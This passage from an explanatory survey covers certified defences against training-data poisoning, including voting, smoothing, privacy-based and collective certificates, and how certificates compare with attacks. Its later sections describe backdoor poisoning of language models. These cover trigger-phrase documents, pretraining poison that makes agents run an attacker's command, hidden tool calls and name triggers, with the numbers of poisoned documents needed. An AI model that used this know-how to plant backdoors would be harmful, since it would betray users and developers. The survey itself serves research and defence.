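With p = 1%, the formula allows no flips if q is 10% and 19 flips if q is 40%. More noise hides more tampering, but learning a model that predicts the right class 99% of the time is much harder when 40% of the labels are flipped at random.

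Rosenfeld's team used only linear classifiers, for which a calculation can bound p without training any noisy models. The certificate therefore holds with certainty, even though the learner is defined using randomness. It was weaker than Levine and Feizi's later voting method, however. On MNIST, Rosenfeld's method had a clean accuracy below 60% and could not certify half the test images against 200 flips, while Levine and Feizi certified half against 645 with an accuracy of 93.9%.

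RAB, a method by Maurice Weber and colleagues, adds noise to the pixels of every training image instead. It can also cover backdoor attacks, but its certificate holds only if the combined size of all the changes to the training set stays within a limit. According to Levine and Feizi, the largest certificate in an early version covered changes equivalent to two pixels across the whole dataset of 13,007 images of ones and sevens. With neural networks, the defender has to estimate the result from a finite number of noisy training runs, so this guarantee too holds only with a stated probability.

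### Guarantees from privacy

Differential privacy was designed to protect the people in a dataset, but it also limits what an attacker can do by poisoning. In PrivaTree, a private decision-tree learner, x poisoned examples can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^(xε), which bounds average accuracy.

The same property can certify one prediction. Suppose a private learner with ε = 0.1 produces a model that predicts "cat" 90% of the time and "dog" 10% of the time. After x changes, the probability of cat is at least 0.9 × e^(−0.1x) and the probability of dog is at most 0.1 × e^(0.1x), so cat remains more likely for up to ten changes.

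The limit on how far the probabilities can move is certain, but the defender usually has to estimate the 90% and 10% by training many models. The certificate also describes the class the learner chooses most often, so a single trained model could still predict "dog", even without an attack.

According to Rose and Oprea, researchers first bounded overall accuracy in 2019 and extended the approach to individual predictions in 2023. In 2026, another team adapted it to the detailed privacy accounting for DP-SGD, the standard private version of gradient descent.

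### A common framework for backdoors

Bagging does not account for how much the attacker changed each example, while RAB keeps every poisoned example in the training set. Rose and Oprea's framework, published in October 2026, combines the strengths of bagging and RAB. For each model, it draws a small random sample of the training set, then adds noise to the features and, optionally, to the labels and the test input.

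The proof compares two probability distributions, one over the noisy samples from the original data and one over those from the poisoned data. An f-divergence measures how different two distributions P and Q are:

D_f(P‖Q) = E_Q[f(P/Q)]

Here P/Q is the ratio of the probabilities that P and Q give to the same outcome, E_Q is the average over outcomes drawn from Q, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If the divergence is small, no learner can behave very differently on the two distributions.

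The simplest case to follow is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. Suppose the attacker has altered 1% of the training images, each by at most ε, and each model trains on 50 randomly drawn images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = ε. The number s of altered images in a sample determines how far apart the two distributions can be:

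| Altered images in the sample | Probability | Largest total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 30.6% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 7.6% | 0.52 |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 0.61 or more |

The values in the last column come from the formula 2Φ(ε√s / 2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Weighted by their probabilities, they sum to about 0.165. The attacker can therefore move at most 16.5 percentage points from the winner to the runner-up, so a lead of 33 points is enough for a certificate. Bagging without noise would have to count all samples with an altered image (39.5%) as lost, so it would need a lead of 79 points.

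In a backdoor attack, the attacker may also alter the test image. If that change can also be as large as ε, the total in this example rises from 0.165 to about 0.45. The required lead rises to 89 points, and even a sample without poison is then no longer safe.

The framework can use several divergences at once, some of which give tighter limits than total variation. It also reproduces the exact certificates of some earlier methods as special cases. The defender can therefore change the noise or the threat model without deriving a new proof by hand. The attacker may replace examples but not insert or delete them.

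Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST experiment and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and their certificates hold with 99.9% confidence. Against a backdoor attack that altered 2% of the training images, they certified over 45% of the test images of ones and sevens, while RAB certified almost none once the attack altered more than 0.5%.

The advantage over plain bagging depends on the attacker making small changes. On MNIST with all ten digits, the advantage was large for changes of size 1 but almost disappeared at size 2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning four pixels from black to white is a change of size 2. Label noise helped only on tasks with two classes, since a model has only the labels to learn the task from.

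### Opening the black box

Nearly all of these certificates treat the models as black boxes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues ask how much this weakens the certificates against label flips. They use the kernel certificate for infinitely wide networks described earlier, which they call ScaLabelCert, to calculate how many label flips each voter can withstand. A second method, EnsembleCert, combines these numbers into a certificate for the vote.

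Suppose seven models vote five to two for cat over dog. An attacker has to turn two cat votes into dog votes to change the result. The black-box certificate allows for each vote changing after one flip, so it covers only one flip. If the five cat votes take 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 flips to change, the smallest successful attack takes 3 + 4 = 7 flips, and the prediction withstands six.

With more than two classes, the attacker has more options. Moving a vote from cat to dog narrows the gap between them by two, while moving it to a third class narrows the gap by one but may take fewer flips. Finding the combination that needs the fewest flips is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items by weight and value. EnsembleCert solves it exactly, in time proportional to the square of the number of models. The number of flips needed to change a model's vote to a particular class is hard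 to compute exactly, so EnsembleCert uses upper and lower bounds, which were nearly equal in the experiments.

On CIFAR-10, a vote of ten models withstood 219 label flips for the median correctly classified image, compared with 173 for a vote of 1,000 models. On MNIST, a vote of 12 models withstood 356 flips, compared with 82 for 1,200 models. The black-box certificate for ten models can never exceed five flips, so it misses almost all of the ten-model vote's robustness on CIFAR-10.

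The 26.5% figure compares votes among the same kind of wide network and is not an improvement on the best earlier certificate. Levine and Feizi certified 392 flips on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 simpler models, by a slightly stricter measure. The result also depends on strong regularisation, which keeps each network from fitting its labels too closely. With weak regularisation, one flip often changed a network's vote, so the black-box assumption was nearly correct, and more models gave larger certificates.

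The choice of certificate can therefore mislead a defender about which learner is more robust. The black-box budget can't exceed half the number of models, so a defender who relies on it has a reason to split the data among more models, even when this makes the vote easier to attack.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that a single wide network trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than votes among networks of the same kind. On the ones and sevens, the single network still had almost 80% certified accuracy at a budget where the best vote's had fallen to zero.

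Elections with districts show how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 labels have equal weight and all favour cat. In a single vote, an attacker must flip 501 of them. If ten groups of 100 each cast one vote, the attacker needs only a bare majority in six groups, which takes 6 × 51 = 306 flips. With 100 groups of ten, the attacker needs six flips in each of 51 groups, which is also 306. Real labels differ in weight and don't all agree, but one of the experiments showed a similar pattern. For wide networks trained as support vector machines on CIFAR-10, the certificate hardly changed over a wide range of group numbers, and a single network did better than any of the votes.

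EnsembleCert can use other certifiers. With Abstract Gradient Training, it improved the certificates for votes among small numbers of ordinary linear models on CIFAR-10. But EnsembleCert needs a way to analyse each voter, which is the original problem of verifying training. So far the experiments cover only label flips. No comparable certificate exists for the individual networks against arbitrary new images, and the only practical assumption there is still that one example can change a vote.

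### How much better could any defence be?

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit that would apply to every learner. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which any learner can classify a given input correctly with some fixed probability. The conjecture is that, in a training set of N examples, an attacker can reduce any learner to guessing on that input with a number of insertions and deletions that is on average of order

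N/n

Intuitively, a learner needs n examples to learn the task, and once about one example in n is poisoned, a typical group of n contains a poisoned example.

A more precise argument starts from two possible worlds in which the input has different correct answers. Wang and colleagues prove that if the total variation distance between the two worlds' distributions of examples is 1%, telling the worlds apart takes on the order of 100 examples. They also prove that an attacker can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other by changing about 1% of it. The number of examples needed is therefore inversely related to the share the attacker must poison.

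The conjecture has been proved for three simplified tasks. In the easiest, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match each group to its label. In the hardest, every input has an unrelated label that the learner must memorise. In the third, the points in each class follow a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction.

If the conjecture holds in general, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, however large the training set. For example, suppose a learner needs 1,000 images to choose the right class with a lead of 40 percentage points. Splitting 50,000 training images among 50 such models gives a lead of about 20 votes, which withstands about ten changes. The conjectured limit is some constant times 50,000/1,000 = 50.

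The conjecture still allows constant-factor improvements large enough to matter, such as raising the typical CIFAR-10 certificate from nine changes to 90. It also assumes an attacker who knows the true data distribution and can both insert and delete examples, so it doesn't set the same limit for attackers who can only flip labels.

It implies that a learner that needs less data gives a stronger defence. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the voters on more varied distortions of each image, such as rotations and colour changes. On CIFAR-10, the models then needed half as much data for the same accuracy, so the team could split the training data into twice as many parts. The vote then withstood roughly twice as many changes at a similar certified accuracy, and more than three times as many on the traffic signs.

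The conjecture also helps explain why nearest-neighbour classifiers had beaten partition aggregation in some earlier tests. Those classifiers compared images by hand-designed features, which already encode knowledge of what makes images similar. When Wang and colleagues gave the voters the same features, partition aggregation became about as robust as the nearest-neighbour classifiers.

### What the new learners cost

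Training many models takes less time than their number suggests, because each model sees so little data. By Levine and Feizi's timings, 50 CIFAR-10 models take about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor, 1,000 take five hours, and 3,000 MNIST models take 13.5 hours. Many models can also be trained in parallel. Finite aggregation with 1,600 models would take about 40 hours at the same time per model as the 50 CIFAR-10 models. In the long term, running all the models for every prediction may take more computation than training them.

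Lost accuracy is harder to make up for. On CIFAR-10, a vote of 50 models misclassifies 30% of clean test images, compared with about 9% for one network trained on all the data. The vote certifies half of all test images against nine insertions or deletions, or 0.02% of the training set. A user who doubts that anyone will attack has little reason to accept the extra errors.

Accuracy drops most on tasks with many classes. When the traffic-sign training set is split into 100 parts, each model trains on an average of only nine images per class, and the vote's accuracy falls to 56%. Rare classes may be missing from most parts.

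If the images can be trusted and only the labels are in doubt, the trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness is much better. With shared features, the CIFAR-10 vote reaches an accuracy of about 90%, with certificates against more than a hundred label flips. But these certificates depend on the data used to learn the features being trustworthy. An attacker who can insert images into that data could influence every classifier in the vote at once, and the certificate would not cover this.

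These certificates cover only the new learner, so a company benefits only if it deploys the voting ensemble. Language models depend on learning from vast amounts of text, so fifty models each trained on a fiftieth of it are a poor substitute for one model trained on all of it.

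## Why do certificates and attacks disagree about the same model?

Certificates often cover a budget far below the one at which attacks succeed. This gap has three possible causes. The certificate may be loose, so the prediction is safer than the proof shows. The attack may be weak, so a better search would need fewer changes. Or the certificate and the attack may measure different things, in which case their numbers aren't comparable.

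### How much of the gap each side explains

In the earlier example, a prediction has a certificate against five changes, and an attack succeeds with 40. If the true tolerance is 39, the attack was the best possible and the certificate missed 34 changes. If the true tolerance is five, the certificate was perfect and the attack used 34 more changes than it needed. Both cases fit the results, but an exact method can distinguish them by finding the true tolerance. If that is 12, the certificate fell short by seven and the attack used 27 changes too many.

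Without an exact method, a stronger attack or a tighter certificate can still explain part of the gap. If a longer search succeeds with 25 changes, at least 15 of the 34 came from the weakness of the first attack. If a more precise certifier also certifies robustness to nine changes, at least four came from the looseness of the first certificate, and the other 15 remain unexplained.

All of this assumes that the certificate and the attack use the same learner, input, filters and measure of damage, and the same random seed if the certificate assumes a fixed one. An attack that succeeds within the certified budget is a sign that the setups differ or that the certificate is unsound.

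The exact mixed-integer method of Sosnin and colleagues avoids such mismatches because it gets both the attack and the certificate from one optimisation problem. The solver can also use known attacks as starting solutions. In the half-moons experiment with up to five flipped labels, earlier methods certified nothing, and the gap between their certificates and the optimal attack was entirely due to the looseness of those certificates.

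Some looseness comes from missing information, and better mathematics alone can't remove it. Researchers often call a certificate "tight" if it is the best possible given the information it uses. The standard certificate for a vote uses only the votes and a record of which examples each model trained on. It is tight because some set of models with the same votes would fail at the next larger budget, but the actual models may be much more robust, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues found when they examined the individual models. Rose and Oprea also list as a limitation that their certificates don't account for the properties of the dataset and the learner.

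### A bound and an attack that nearly met

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, computed a bound and a matching attack with the same algorithm. Their defender removes outliers with the two filters described earlier that measure an example's distance from the centre of its class, then trains a linear support vector machine. In the main experiments, the filters use the true centres, which a real defender wouldn't know. The attacker adds εn poisoned examples to n clean ones.

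Training chooses the model with the lowest total loss, so this total can't be higher than it would be for any other model θ. Each poisoned example adds at most the largest loss that θ has on any example the filters let through. Divided by the number of clean examples, the total loss after poisoning is therefore at most

average loss of θ on the clean data + ε × largest loss of θ on any example that passes the filters

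For instance, if θ has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and at most 0.1 on any example that passes, adding 30% poison can't push the total above 0.06. The hinge loss used here is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so the trained model can misclassify at most 6% of the clean examples.

To find a good θ, the algorithm repeatedly finds the permitted example that the current model fits worst, adds it to a list and adjusts the model. The lowest bound found along the way is the defender's certificate, and the list of examples is the attack. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that with enough data, the training loss under this attack approaches the bound.

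They tested this on 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7 and on 1,800 images of dogs and fish. Even with 30% poison, the bound on the training loss stayed below 0.1 on both datasets, and the attack reached that bound. The bounds on test error were 7% for the digits and 10% for the dogs and fish, but no attack they tried caused more than 4%. Since the attack reaches the bound on training loss, the gap arises in the step from training loss to test error. An attack designed to maximise test error might raise it somewhat above 4%.

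Two simpler attacks caused clearly less damage than the new attack. Inserting copies of real examples with the wrong label was too weak, and a gradient attack seemed to get stuck. A tester who had only these two attacks would have seen a gap between the measured damage and the certified bound, and might have wrongly concluded that the bound was loose.

On text, the bound and the attack were much further apart. Steinhardt and colleagues used the Enron emails and 25,000 IMDB reviews, and described each text by the words it contains. A real text either contains a word or doesn't, but the bound also covers impossible texts that contain, say, 0.3 of a word, which makes it looser. The attacker can only use possible texts, and finding the most harmful ones is a hard integer optimization problem. For IMDB, with 89,527 distinct words, the solver couldn't find even an approximate solution, so the team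 rounded fractional texts at random, which weakened the attack. The loose bound and the weakened attack both contribute to the gap, in unknown proportions.

Even so, the 2017 attack raised the test error on IMDB from 12% to 23% by adding 3% poisoned data. The reviews contain many irrelevant words, so an attacker can do harm with data that isn't unusual enough for the filters to remove. Later attacks by Koh and colleagues raised the error to 29%, but the filters they faced removed less data, so the results don't show how far the 2017 attack was from the best possible one.

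The bound and the attack also disagreed on the digits when the filters had to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data. An attack with 30% poison raised the test error from 1% to 40%, far above the bound of 7%. On the dogs and fish, it raised the error from 1% to 22%. The attacker placed the poison to shift the estimated centres, so the filters accepted examples they would otherwise have removed. This doesn't contradict the bound, which applies only to filters that know the true centres. With at most 5% poison, the digits still appeared safe, with a loss of no more than 0.12. That figure isn't a strict guarantee, because the calculation for estimated centres includes a random search for the worst case.

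The main bound depends on several assumptions as well:

- The model's loss on the clean training data must be close to its loss on new data, which requires enough examples and suitable regularisation.
- The filters must not remove clean examples that matter much to the model.
- The loss must be convex, which excludes neural networks, because an attacker might steer their training into a bad local minimum.
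- The attacker can add examples but not alter existing ones.

The first two are approximations, so the result is an approximate bound, not a strict certificate. The calculation also needs the clean data, which the defender of a deployed system may not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage.

### One poisoned dataset for the whole test set

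The number of pointwise certificates is a lower bound on how many predictions survive an attack on the whole test set. The bound can be too low because it allows for a different poisoned dataset for each test input, whereas a real attacker usually has to use the same one for all of them.

Suppose five models vote on three photographs, and all three are classified as "cat" by three votes to two:

| Photograph | Models that vote "cat" |
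|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 |
| C | 1, 4, 5 |

An attacker who controls one model can change any one of these predictions, so a pointwise method certifies none. But no model votes "cat" on all three photographs, so at least one prediction survives whichever model the attacker picks. For example, controlling model 1 changes A and C, and controlling model 3 changes A and B. A collective certificate proves that at least one prediction survives, though it can't identify in advance which one. If the attacker controls two models, the collective certificate loses this advantage, because models 1 and 3 together can change all three predictions.

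*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates collective certificates for bagging. A solver searches for the attack that changes the most predictions at once. This problem is NP-hard, so for larger tasks the paper splits the test inputs into groups, finds the worst attack on each group and adds up the changed predictions. This calculation allows the attacker a different poisoned dataset for each group, which makes the certificate looser but still valid. If each group contains only one input, the result is the pointwise certificate.

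The table shows the share of 10,000 test predictions that are certain to stay the same. Each model trains on its own part of the data, which a hash chooses. An insertion or deletion counts as one change and a modification as two. Fashion-MNIST consists of small images of clothing, while Bank and Electricity are tables of records.

| Dataset | Models | Changes | Pointwise | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
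| Bank | 20 | 2 | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Bank | 20 | 4 | 57.8% | 59.7% |
| Electricity | 20 | 2 | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Electricity | 20 | 4 | 94.6% | 96.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 5 | 93.1% | 94.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 10 | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5 | 72.7% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 53.2% | 59.1% |

The gains range from about one to six percentage points, but they are larger as a share of the predictions at risk. On Electricity with two changes, the pointwise count allows for 262 changed predictions and the collective certificate for 179, or 32% fewer. This relative gain usually shrinks as the attacker's budget grows, because the attacker has more ways to change many weak predictions at once.

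The image results use the grouping method. Without it, the solver reached its time limit, and on CIFAR-10 with five changes it certified only 74.3%. A looser formulation that is easier to solve can therefore give a better certificate when the solver can't finish the exact one.

Collective certificates still assume that an attacker fully controls every model whose training data they change. In ordinary bagging, where each model trains on a random sample, a few records may by chance appear in more than half of the samples. Under that assumption, an attacker who controls those records can decide the vote. With 20 models on the Bank dataset, both the pointwise and the collective certificates for ordinary bagging fell to zero at an attack budget of two.

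The difference was much larger in Sabanayagam and colleagues' exact results for wide graph networks. With four label flips, no predictions were certified pointwise, but more than 40% were certified collectively. Part of the difference may arise because a vote certificate assumes that a captured model gives whichever answer is worst for each test input. In a real model, the flips that push some predictions towards one class can make it harder to push others the opposite way. The choice of measure can also change how learners rank. With two flips, the network APPNP was the most robust by the pointwise measure and SGC by the collective one.

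The relevant certificate depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to damage a spam filter in general has to find one poisoned dataset that affects many emails, so the collective certificate applies. A loan applicant who cares about a single decision needs the pointwise certificate, because a collective guarantee that 92% of decisions will stay the same doesn't protect any particular decision.

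### Other mismatches

Certificates often measure how many predictions stay the same, whereas attack papers usually report accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with five changes to the training data, Chen and colleagues certify that 78.5% of the voting ensemble's predictions stay the same, but only that 61.5% are correct after the attack. Most of the difference is wrong predictions that the attacker can't change. An attack can also correct a mistake, which counts as a changed prediction but raises accuracy.

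Certificates normally cover an attacker who knows everything about the training process. Sosnin and colleagues' exact method also covers one who watches the weights during training and adapts the attack. Many attack papers make similar assumptions. Calzavara and colleagues call full knowledge a conservative assumption, and Steinhardt and colleagues argue that relying on secrecy is poor security practice because a determined attacker can often work out a system's details. But an attacker who mislabels emails from a fake mailbox rarely knows everyone else's emails. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* describes experiments with an "omniscient attacker" as mostly pedagogical.

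A certificate can cover many more poisoned records if the attacker doesn't know the order of the training data. With Abstract Gradient Training, the interval method of Sosnin and colleagues, the certificate has to hold even if all the poison falls in one batch. Suppose a model trains once on two million records, in batches of 10,000, and tolerates up to 100 poisoned records per batch. The certificate then covers only 100 poisoned records in total. If the attacker doesn't know the order and the poison is spread at random, 10,000 poisoned records would put about 50 in each batch, and the chance that any batch contains more than 100 is below one in a million. Keeping the order secret would therefore raise the certified budget a hundredfold, with a tiny chance of failure.

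The budget is an assumption that neither a certificate nor an attack can check. Certificates and attacks also tend to use very different budgets. Levine and Feizi's typical CIFAR-10 certificate covers 0.02% of the training set, whereas the attacks on filters usually add 3%. A certificate at 0.02% and a successful attack at 3% don't conflict, and neither shows whether the model is robust at budgets in between.

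### Certificates and attacks side by side

Few papers report a certificate and an attack for the same model, data and budget. Chen and colleagues ran all their experiments on unpoisoned data, which they describe as common practice for certified defences. The table collects comparisons from 2017 to 2026. In it, "safe" means certified, and "changed" means an attack succeeded.

| Source | Learner and data | Budget | Certificate | Attack |
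|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Filtered linear classifier, digits 1 and 7 | 30% added | Error at most 7% | Error up to 4% |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Filtered linear classifier, dogs and fish | 30% added | Error at most 10% | Error up to 4% |
| Meyer and colleagues | Decision tree of depth 1, COMPAS | 0.5% of labels | 9.3% safe | 4% changed |
| Li, Wang and Wang | Nearest neighbours, CIFAR-10 | 150 examples | 36% safe | 64% changed |
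| Sabanayagam and colleagues | Infinitely wide graph network, Cora-ML | 4 of 20 labels | 0% safe | 100% changed |
| Gupta and colleagues (2025) | Linear classifiers, Census Income | Smallest number of flips | At least 87 on average | 2,542 on average |
| Sosnin and colleagues (2026) | Linear model, half-moons | Up to 5 of 100 labels | Equal to the attack | Proven optimal |

The gap closes completely in three rows, where either the learner has a simple structure or the training set is tiny. It stays wide for the linear classifiers and for the decision tree, even though that tree has only one split. None of these comparisons includes an ordinary neural network, so we can't tell from them how large the gap usually is for such networks.

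### When a loose certificate is enough

Narrowing the gap is worth the effort only if the number of records an attacker could plausibly forge lies between the certified number and the number the attack needs. Suppose again that the certificate covers five changes and an attack succeeds with 40. If a clinic is sure that at most three of its records could be forged, the prediction is safe whether the true tolerance is five or 39. If an attacker could plausibly forge 100, the prediction is unsafe, and a better certifier wouldn't help.

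A loose certificate also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Before Drews and colleagues built their verifier for decision trees, a user could only try attacks and hope that no better one existed. Steinhardt and colleagues make the same point about defences in general, and the filters that Koh and colleagues later defeated are evidence for it. Loose certificates are still unreliable for comparing models, because some may be looser than others.

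The argument for testing with attacks is that they show what could go wrong with the model people actually use. A tester can give the simulated attacker realistic knowledge and a realistic budget, and measure damage that matters to users, such as spam that gets through. Certificates often require a different learner, or cover too few changes to the training data to affect practical decisions much. Steinhardt and colleagues quote Battista Biggio and colleagues, who recommend that designers predict the most relevant attacks and prepare for them in advance.

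Testing a model with attacks helps find weaknesses and decide which to fix first, but it is a poor way to establish that the model is safe, especially if the tests use only older attacks or don't target the defence in place. For a model that no certifier can handle, the proven tolerance is zero, and attacks are the main evidence available.

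## What is known about poisoning of models too large to verify?

No existing method can certify a large language model against poisoning of all its training data. Such a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, by training on hundreds of billions of tokens of text, much of it from websites that outsiders can edit. Interval methods can't usefully bound the result of such long training because their intervals widen with every step. One of the experiments below, on 100 billion tokens, took about 120,000 steps, compared with about 200 in the electricity experiment with Abstract Gradient Training. Almost all the evidence about these models therefore comes from attacks.

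### 250 documents at every size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known attack experiment. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all those with 7 or 13 billion parameters, received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random and ran each setup with three random seeds.

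A poisoned document begins with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeds if the trained model produces gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

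The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Earlier experiments assumed the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, the team continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. In another, the team fine-tuned a finished chat model, training it further on a small, specialised dataset. The poisoned examples taught it to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples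 from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

For prompts with the trigger, the true tolerance of these learners is therefore below 250 inserted documents. Attacks with 100 documents failed, but this doesn't show that the tolerance is above 100, because the team used one simple kind of poison and didn't search for the most harmful documents.

### What later experiments added

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also did not determine whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned data, and they trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

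Some of the same researchers took up the first two questions a year later in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, aiming to make the agent run a harmful command of the attacker's choice. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest agent produced the harmful command in 51% of attempts. Given 32 attempts at each test prompt, it produced the command at least once on 93% of the prompts.

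With 250 documents, the same attack failed in all five runs. With 2,500, one agent with 4 billion parameters produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, and smaller agents did so on 0.1% or none. With 50,000, the rate was 21% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters but only 0.8% for one with 4 billion. The results for 2,500 and 50,000 documents each come from a single run, and repeated runs in the main experiment varied widely, so they don't establish how many documents the attack needs. It may need more because the behaviour is more complex, because post-training removes weak backdoors, or both.

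*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when nearly half the data was poisoned, and success became common from about 1,000. This supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but 250 is clearly not enough for every behaviour.

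The evidence on model size is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, the attack's success rate rose from 13% of prompts for the smallest model to 93% for the largest. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend after fine-tuning. Their poison favoured one company over a competitor and used no trigger. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the preferences of every base model shifted by about 19 to 21 percentage points. After clean fine-tuning, the shift was 7.4 points in a model with 65 million parameters and 2.6 in one with 1.3 billion. The two papers study different behaviours and mostly different sizes, so neither trend can safely be extrapolated to much larger models.

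### Clean data can help the attacker

Draganov and colleagues found that clean data can weaken their attack if the defender has enough of it and knows it is clean. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which clean data makes a backdoor stronger.

In one experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The team then fine-tuned a new copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that the original model had written for other users. This copy answered 72% of prompts containing "Michael" in German and answered other prompts in English.

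Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the name and the number task always occur together, so these examples don't show which of the two goes with German. Clean examples of the same task without the name rule out the task as the trigger, which leaves the name. Clean data had the same effect in a small image classifier. With 500 poisoned digits, a trigger patch caused 10% of certain test digits to be misread as sevens, and adding 9,000 more clean digits raised this to 61%.

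A defender who trains a model only on a suspicious dataset may therefore find nothing wrong with the data. A robustness certificate for one training set would also not carry over to a larger set with the same poison and more clean data.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a partial theoretical explanation of why small amounts of poison can be enough, using a model with a single neuron. If the model's internal features stay fixed during training, an attacker who reduces the poisoned share of the training data by a factor of 100 needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the features adapt to the data, the trigger only has to be about three times as strong. Experiments with image classifiers showed the same advantage for the attacker.

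The exact kernel certificates apply to infinitely wide networks, which have fixed features. These networks may therefore be harder to backdoor than ordinary ones, which would make the certificates a poor guide to real models. The theory does not prove that a constant number of documents is enough to poison a language model.

### Why a percentage can mislead

Limiting untrusted sources to a fixed percentage of the training data can protect a model trained on a small dataset but fail to protect one trained on a larger dataset. Suppose the limit is 0.001% of training tokens. With 12 billion tokens, this allows about 70 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, fewer than in their failed attacks. With 260 billion tokens, it allows about 1,500, six times as many as a successful attack needed.

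A guarantee against backdoors should therefore state a number of poisoned documents rather than a percentage of the training data. A percentage can still be useful for studying general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), for example, models how a language model's performance on clean text declines as the poisoned share grows.

The near-constant number of poisoned examples also suggests that more clean data does little to protect ordinary training. But if the Lethal Dose Conjecture is true, the best possible learner could tolerate more poison as its training set grows.

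### What a voting certificate would cost

Partition aggregation is the obvious way to certify such models because it works with any kind of model. Each poisoned document can reduce the winner's lead by two votes, so withstanding 250 of them requires a lead of 501 votes, and therefore at least 501 models even if the vote is unanimous. The table shows how this requirement would divide 260 billion training tokens.

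| Poisoned documents | Fewest models | Training tokens per model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 201 | 1.3 billion |
| 250 | 501 | 0.52 billion |
| 2,500 | 5,001 | 52 million |
| 50,000 | 100,001 | 2.6 million |

At 20 tokens per parameter, 0.52 billion tokens suit a model with 26 million parameters, a five-hundredth the size of the original. Training all 501 models would take about a five-hundredth of the computing power used for the original, so the main drawback is lost ability. Giving each model 260 billion tokens of its own would require 130 trillion tokens in total.

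These figures assume that all the models agree. If 60% vote for the winner and 40% for the runner-up, a lead of 501 votes requires 2,505 models, each trained on about 0.1 billion tokens. Models this weak would probably disagree often, so the number needed could be higher.

### How to vote on a sentence

Votes are easy to count for classifiers but hard to count for language models, which rarely write exactly the same paragraph. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore has the models vote on one token at a time. Every model adds the winning token to its text before the next vote, so they all continue from the same words. The models can also vote on short phrases, which takes fewer rounds but usually splits the vote more.

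The defender must also decide which changes count as failures. Ghitu and Wicker call an answer stable if the attacker can't change any of its tokens, and valid if the attacker can't turn it into one of a given set of harmful answers. Stability is often stricter than necessary, since changing "wipe the counter" to "clean the counter" violates it but leaves the answer just as safe.

Suppose 21 models vote on the next word of some cleaning advice. "Rinse" gets 13 votes, "wipe" gets six, and "mix", which would begin a dangerous instruction, gets two. An attacker needs to control four of the "rinse" models to make "wipe" win by ten votes to nine, and six to make "mix" win with eight votes, against seven for "rinse" and six for "wipe". The certificate for stability, which guarantees that the result won't change, therefore holds against three corrupted models. The certificate for validity, which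 guarantees that a harmful answer won't win, holds against five, but it covers only the harmful answers that the defender has listed.

### Certificates for parts of the pipeline

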